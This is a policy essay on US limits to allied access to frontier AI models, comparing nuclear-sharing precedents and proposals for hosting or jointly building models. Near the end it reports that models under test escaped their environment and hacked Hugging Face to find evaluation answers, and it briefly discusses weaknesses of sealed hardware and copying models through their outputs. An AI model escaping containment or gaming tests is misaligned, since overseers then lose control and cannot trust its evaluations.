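Interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on August 25 and 26. Their statement, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. The wording closely follows the American order of June 2, except that the order promised trusted partners "early" access. The ministers also discussed which features of a model should lead governments to examine it more closely.

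This is the nearest the United States has come to a joint public commitment on access with its closest intelligence partners, but it is weak. The statement does not specify which models it covers, who will receive them or how soon "timely" is, and it does not stop Washington from sending another letter like the one of June 12.

In November the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The Financial Times counted nine governments, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) lists the eight besides the United States as Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

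Other reports add a tenth signatory. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) includes Singapore, and *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) also counts nine partners besides the United States, so the total was probably ten. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to join a week later.

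The signatories agreed to identify infrastructure that China could interfere with and to better protect AI technologies that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage. They will set up five working groups but have imposed no immediate trade restrictions. The reported terms do not guarantee access to American models. India, Qatar and the Emirates signed although they have no defense treaty with Washington, while many NATO members were not among the first signatories. A country's place in the supply chain seems to have mattered more for this agreement than a formal alliance.

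### The American case for the restriction

The government never published a full explanation. Its letter gave no specific details of the danger, although RUSI quotes it as referring to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Officials' later statements and the events suggest several reasons.

Mythos is dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and in a government test Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. If a bypass had given Fable 5's users the same abilities, every day of delay would have given attackers more time. The government could also quickly reverse a mistaken shutdown, but it could never reverse the leak of a warhead design or a model's weights.

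Anthropic accepted part of this reasoning. It had withheld Mythos from the public and said governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that officials had acted on thin evidence and without a transparent legal process. Even the Center for American Progress thought the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

But the danger does not explain why the government restricted access by nationality. A bypass works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a ban on foreigners would have left much of the problem even if Anthropic had been able to enforce it. The Amazon report also concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it gave no obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted foreign defenders, whom Anthropic had already trusted with a less restricted model.

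A more ordinary explanation is that officials may have used the law they had. Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict foreign access quickly, sometimes through a letter to a single company, while Congress had created no equivalent power to recall a dangerous model at home. The harm to allies would then be partly a side effect, though the department could have reduced it by exempting the countries on the 2025 list.

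The administration also wants to keep the American lead. Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and criticized Europe for losing its way (*Trump puts allies on notice*). Lutnick said the work on Fable 5 would strengthen American leadership in AI. Cutting off paying customers seems unlikely to do that, unless officials thought foreign governments would offer something in return for access.

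Some critics suspect that officials acted out of hostility to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Defense Department in court after refusing to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have made officials less patient. But the government also held back an OpenAI model, even though it was on better terms with that company, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

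### What allies objected to

Within a week of the directive, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. According to the German Marshall Fund, prominent critics called the directive a self-inflicted mistake that had weakened shared defenses. This is the most persuasive objection, because attackers operate across borders. An unfixed flaw in software that a Dutch company maintains and American hospitals use exposes the hospitals too.

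Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron called for wider access to Mythos. He argued that Europe needed such tools to protect critical infrastructure. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, objected to the process, telling Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls so that all would apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

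Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes, in particular, does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need to handle one. Britain's record supports the point about evidence, since its testers have found serious weaknesses that developers then fixed.

Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government because its Canadian staff had lost access to the models. HSF Kramer advised international companies to prepare for sudden cutoffs of AI tools they depend on.

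### How allies responded

Allied governments have tried to depend less on American models without giving them up. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what it called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. The European Commission proposed new European computing infrastructure and open-source tools, and in July it published an action plan to arrange secure access to advanced models. RUSI doubts that sovereign models would bring real independence. Building a competitive model also takes much longer than losing access to one.

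Adding a second American supplier protects allies less than it appears to. While the EU waited for Mythos, it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A second supplier helps if one company changes its policy, but the US government could send OpenAI the same letter.

Open models avoid that problem because users can keep the weights, and many of the most popular ones are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the German Marshall Fund, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. An American restriction meant to guard against China could therefore push some partners toward Chinese models.

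Allies have also kept negotiating. On November 10 Canada signed the Paris Declaration, along with other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) affirms that no state or company can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. As a diplomatic statement, it gives its signatories no right to use a model.

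The EU has a stronger tool in its own law, the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to the most powerful general-purpose models and to fine companies that refuse up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* warned in May that developers might not comply and that the US government could still decide who got access. If the EU demanded a model that the United States had closed to foreign nationals, the developer would have to disobey one of them.

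## Does the case for sharing extend to frontier AI?

Allies can use American AI models, but they can't count on keeping them. Britain received warhead designs in 1958 that no later president could take back, and Australia is to own its submarine reactors. An ally might hope to get a frontier model on similarly lasting terms. The argument that it will runs as follows:

1. The United States has shared dangerous technology with a close ally when the ally could nearly make it already, or when Washington could keep control of it.
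2. Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that made capability and control matter.
3. A given ally is capable enough or would accept enough control, and the other conditions for sharing also hold.
4. The United States will therefore probably share frontier AI with that ally.

If "share" means selling access over the internet, the conclusion is already true. The conclusion is more interesting if sharing means giving an ally something it could keep using if it were cut off, such as the model weights or a machine that runs them.

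The argument is a prediction about whether Washington will share model weights, not a judgment about whether it should. A reader could accept it and still think that Eisenhower was reckless to share nuclear secrets with Britain in 1958, or that Britain deserves the weights even if Washington is likely to refuse. The prediction is tentative because the claim about past sharing rests on only six decisions and fits the sale of Polaris poorly.

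### What each ally would bring

Four of the six conditions for sharing depend mainly on the ally. The table applies them to Britain, Australia and two countries that matter to the chip industry.

| | Britain | Australia | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Expert testers, no leading AI company of its own | No leading AI company | No leading AI company | Its own models, behind the leaders |
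| Return | Testing, researchers, intelligence | Minerals, sites and power for data centers | Chipmaking machines | Key inputs for chips, a large market |
| Shared threat | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its main chip firm also sells to China | Yes |
| Secrecy | Five Eyes member | Five Eyes member | NATO ally outside the Five Eyes | Treaty ally outside the Five Eyes |

Probably none of the four could build a leading model within three years without help, so none has the capability Britain had in 1958. Britain comes closest. It has strong researchers, and Google DeepMind was founded there, but DeepMind belongs to an American company, and Britain has little frontier development of its own, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

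Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute, and even that depends on American goodwill. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By October 11 the administration had reversed course, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain exchanged weapon designs with the United States in 1958, but now it trades test results for access to models, and those results would not help it build a model if the access stopped.

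Australia has less to trade. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney says the country waited two months for Mythos Preview. The Centre advises against building a frontier model, since training one is forecast to cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027. It wants Australia to press for priority access, or for a tiered system in which security agencies and vetted organizations get the strongest models. Australia was in a similar position before AUKUS, with money and useful territory but no industry of its own, and the United States agreed to supply it with sealed reactors.

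The Netherlands has the strongest bargaining position of the four. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Britain could use its uranium ore as leverage only once, but chipmakers need new machines and repairs from ASML every year. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) compared four ways AI might develop and found two kinds of US–European cooperation likely to be worthwhile in all of them: securing the supply of lithography and working jointly on testing and standards. Japan also controls key inputs to the AI supply chain and sees the same threats as Washington, according to RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025).

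So far, however, allies haven't gained secure access in return for what they offer. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain pact, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models, as Axios reported.

The two remaining conditions are control and legal permission. Control depends on how the United States shares the model. The requirements for permission are unusually vague. The Atomic Energy Act specifies what an ally must do to qualify for each level of help, but no American statute does the same for AI. An administration could therefore approve an ally quickly, without waiting for Congress, but the next administration could withdraw that approval just as quickly.

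### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear history to AI and collects the usual objections. AI is software, which inspectors can't count or weigh as they can uranium. It changes faster than institutions can respond. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. It is useful across the whole economy, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

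Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ greatly. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Some of the works she reviews answer the objection about verification more directly. They suggest that governments could monitor the advanced chips that AI needs, which are physical objects from a few suppliers, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material.

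This is a good argument for studying the history, but it doesn't support the prediction that the United States will treat AI as it treated warheads and reactors. A warning or a concept can be useful even if the two technologies have little in common. The prediction is justified only if they are alike in whatever drove the earlier decisions. Four differences between them are relevant here.

**Ownership.** The US government owned the warhead designs it gave to Britain. Companies own the leading AI models, so an ally needs the company's agreement as well as the president's. The government's power over those companies is growing. By July 2026 the White House was deciding which firms could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). But a government can more easily stop a company from sharing a model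 than make it share one. Companies have a reason to sell access, because they want foreign customers, but they also have a reason to keep the weights, which are their most valuable asset.

**Age.** A warhead design can stay useful for decades, while an AI model soon has rivals. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by more than six months overall, but by only about three months in some abilities. The United States would give away less by sharing last year's model because the ally could download something nearly as good. Nuclear sharing was likewise easier when it added little to what the ally could do alone. But a model's danger fades more slowly than its lead. A model that can break into a hospital's network today can still do so next year if the hospital hasn't fixed its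 software.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the theft doesn't create a shortfall in an inventory as stolen plutonium would. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review who favor controlling chips accept that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Through remote access, the United States can give an ally most of the benefit of a frontier AI model while keeping the model itself in the country. It could not do this with warhead designs in 1958, because Britain had to have a design to benefit from it.

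Remote access is the strongest reason to doubt the prediction. An American official who wants to help an ally search its software for flaws can approve an account, monitor its use and close it if something goes wrong. Transferring the weights would ordinarily help the ally only a little more, and it could not be undone. The nuclear record therefore gives some reason to expect sharing with close allies, but little reason to expect that it will include the weights.

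### One request, three designs

Suppose Britain asks to run a leading American model in a British data center. It wants to use the model to search government and hospital software for flaws, and wants the model to keep working if Washington changes its mind about sharing it. The United States could base its answer on the 1958 agreement, NATO nuclear sharing or AUKUS.

**An exchange like the one in 1958** would give Britain a copy of the weights, the software that runs them and perhaps the training methods. In return, Britain would share research and test results. It would need a large stock of advanced chips and a site that could keep out foreign spies. Researchers at RAND have defined five levels of security for model weights, and only the top two are meant to stop determined states. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no AI company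 in 2024 met even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Reaching the top levels might require intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones. The US government planned high-security storage and detailed access logs for its own reviews of new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it would be unlikely to ask less of an ally.

Britain would have real independence under this design. But if Congress applied the 1958 test, Britain would have to show that it could already build a frontier model, and it can't. The weights would also give Britain more than the warhead blueprints did, because British factories still had to turn the blueprints into bombs, whereas a model works as soon as it is loaded onto suitable computers. British engineers could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and so could anyone who stole it from them. The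 United States would have to trust every later British government as well as the present one.

**Custody, as in NATO.** An American company or agency would run the model in a data center on British soil, hold the encryption keys and answer British queries. This is the easiest design to build, because cloud companies already do something similar. Amazon, for example, is building a Top Secret cloud for the Australian government that should start operating in 2027. If Britain seized the building, encryption would prevent it from reading the disks, much as permissive action links prevent anyone without the codes from arming American bombs.

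The comparison is weaker for use. The president would release NATO's bombs once, in a war, whereas government staff might query a model thousands of times a day. American officials would therefore have to give standing permission and check the records afterward. Those records would be sensitive because they would show an American operator which flaws Britain had found in its own networks. Technical protections could hide some of this from the operator but would also make misuse harder to spot.

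The larger problem is that American custody doesn't give Britain what it asked for. The order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so it would have cut off their access to an American-run model whether it was in London or Virginia. Britain would get faster responses, some assurance about where its data was stored and a visible American commitment, which is roughly what countries that host American bombs get.

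Under a **sealed equipment** arrangement like the one in AUKUS, Britain would own servers containing a model that it could use but not read. The weights would be decrypted only inside special processors, which would erase the keys if opened. The servers could run without any connection to the United States. Parts of this technology exist, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some of the protections, and Britain would have that access for years.

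A welded submarine reactor is safer to hand over than an AI model on a sealed server. Cutting open the reactor would disable the submarine, leave marks for inspectors to find and yield material that Australia has no plant to process. Someone who broke into the server could get a perfect copy of the model, then hide the damage or blame a hardware fault. Britain could also learn a good deal without opening the server, by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them.

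Maintenance is the harder problem. An American submarine reactor can run for 33 years on its original fuel, but a sealed model would fall behind within months, and its safeguards would need repairs. In June, for example, Anthropic had to train a new filter for Fable 5. A sealed model could receive that kind of repair only if the machine accepted updates from the developer, and the same channel could carry a shutdown order. Britain could refuse all updates, but then it would own an aging model with known weaknesses. The developer could make the license expire every few months, which would limit the harm from a stolen machine but also give Washington a regular chance to end the arrangement.

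| | Exchange | Custody | Sealed equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | Britain | The American operator | Nobody, if the seal holds |
| Who can see British queries | Britain | Probably the American operator | Britain |
| What works after a cutoff | Everything | Nothing | The existing model, without repairs, until any license expires |
| Where it fails | The United States can't undo it | Britain can still lose access overnight | The model dates quickly and the seal may not hold |

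Whoever hosts a model must also contain it. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, recounts how models OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company, to find the answers to their evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute found alarming behavior in Mythos 5 the same month. A developer can watch for such behavior and respond when it runs the model itself, but not when the model runs on a disconnected machine in another country. Britain would therefore need its own engineers to do this.

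If the United States agreed to any of these designs, it would most likely choose custody for its newest models, since it would give up the least control that way. It might allow a sealed copy of an older model, which would be less of a loss if the seal failed. The University of Surrey paper recommends that Britain run frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch", and that it negotiate guarantees of access between governments. Britain would need both, because a local machine that depends on an American key offers little protection by itself, and a guarantee works only if the government that gave it honors it.

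### Proposals for building a model together

Allies could also help build a model instead of asking for a finished one. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of developing the most powerful AI by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he said this would happen whether people liked it or not. He also recommended a coalition of allies, but did not treat it as inevitable. He wrote that it might look like the Quebec Agreement, with Britain bringing DeepMind, Japan and South Korea bringing their place in the chip supply chain, and other democracies adding industrial strength.

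The Quebec Agreement did help to finish the bomb, and Aschenbrenner is right that it combined pooled resources with a promise of mutual consent. But it is a poor model for a lasting partnership, because it contained no clear promise of exchange after the war, Congress didn't know about it, and Britain gave up its say over the bomb in 1948. Aschenbrenner partly anticipated this, since he wanted Congress involved and thought the secrecy of the Manhattan Project should not be repeated. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the leading AI companies had not merged and no coordinated democratic coalition had appeared, though some of Aschenbrenner's forecasts had years left to run.

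Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, prefers the F-35 as a precedent. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies to build huge computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Allies would share the cost and supply chips, researchers and energy. The clusters would be in the United States under American security, and the US government would make the final decisions after consulting the others. Either users in member countries would access the model remotely, or licensed bodies in each country would receive the weights and accept monitoring.

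Belfield compares this second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. The comparison makes the transfer look safer than it would be. Power stations use low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich much further to make a bomb, but someone can misuse a frontier model without further processing.

Belfield ranked the allied project against a purely American one and a private one on seven qualities. It came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, but he is candid that feasibility is the main difficulty. The F-35 is also only a partly encouraging precedent for allies, because Britain helped pay for the aircraft's development but didn't get its source code. An ally that joined Belfield's project on similar terms might pay for a model and still be unable to change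 it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that would give allies more power. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan borrows from Intelsat, an international organization set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would agree to ban frontier training outside it.

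The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock the weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

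That would make the power to cut off access mutual, which it has not been in any of the nuclear cases. The details need work, as Forethought expects. For example, if there were nine founders, any six could unlock the weights. Six allies would therefore have the technical means to do so without the United States, even though the voting rules would let Washington block a release, and an American president would probably notice that gap. Forethought thinks the United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, and that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if it refused. It admits that such threats look far-fetched today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close.

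Another group of researchers, Abecassis and colleagues, wants allies to build a model without the United States. They argue that mid-sized economies must otherwise choose between "dependency" on foreign models and the "weakness" of doing without them. They estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. But 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and a partnership could pool their skills along with computers and data. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford.

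Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that the real price would be far higher, about $500 billion over four years. This covers the whole enterprise, including experiments, salaries and buying existing companies. The project would need about three million advanced chips and the power output of five or six large nuclear reactors. He calls his figures rough, but his total is probably the better guide because a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for more than one training run.

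Leicht also doubts that the most useful allies would join. The United States could offer any of them data centers and exemptions from export controls in return for staying out, and Britain, Japan and South Korea all depend on the United States for their security. He expects the core members to be the EU, Canada and Australia. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the plan for a partnership, point out that newer techniques let data centers in different countries work on the same training run. They accept that nobody has yet shown the most attractive of these techniques working at the scale of the largest models, and that pooling Europe's chips would not increase their number.

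A more modest proposal would share computers instead of models. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, opens the US Department of Energy's supercomputers to AI research by American companies. All 24 partners the department announced that December were American. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) proposes that Congress extend the same kind of research agreement to Britain and Australia. They would get advance approval for agreed defense projects and case-by-case review for others. A model trained on Australian sonar recordings would belong to Australia.

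Sofi's plan would require the least of the United States, because allies would borrow time on American computers and bring their own data. Allies that had taken their finished models home would also still have them after a cutoff. The main risk would fall on the allies. Australia would have to put some of its most secret submarine data on American computers and rely on technical safeguards to keep American officials from reading it. Sofi acknowledges that recent American policy has made Australians wary of this, and that the two countries don't recognize each other's security clearances.

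### Would sharing be wise?

Supporters of these plans disagree about whether more frontier developers would make the world safer. Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a while, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. A separate partnership of middle powers would add another competitor. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey answer that an ally that only has access to a model has no say in how it is trained, whereas a partnership of democracies could choose to put trustworthiness first. They concede that nothing would force it to. A new developer that started far behind would also be under pressure to catch up, which would make it harder to be careful.

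One argument for American sharing is that allies may otherwise build their own systems. According to the University of Surrey paper, Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States might have denied it the GPS signal. Unexplained limits on AI could lead to similar duplication. Belfield and Forethought both argue that allies might also check an American government that wanted to misuse a very powerful model. Neither benefit requires giving each ally a copy of the weights, and every additional copy would give foreign spies another target. Belfield writes that this debate is still influenced by the case of Klaus Fuchs, who joined the Manhattan Project with the British team and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

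The case for letting allies test models is much stronger. Testing requires little from the developer, the United States can stop it at any time, and fixing the flaws that British testers find protects American users too. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* argues for a wider version, in which the United States and a core group of allies would jointly study what hostile states could do with frontier AI. This work would not protect an ally from a cutoff, but it would give its officials an independent view of how dangerous a model is before they decide whether to ask for it.
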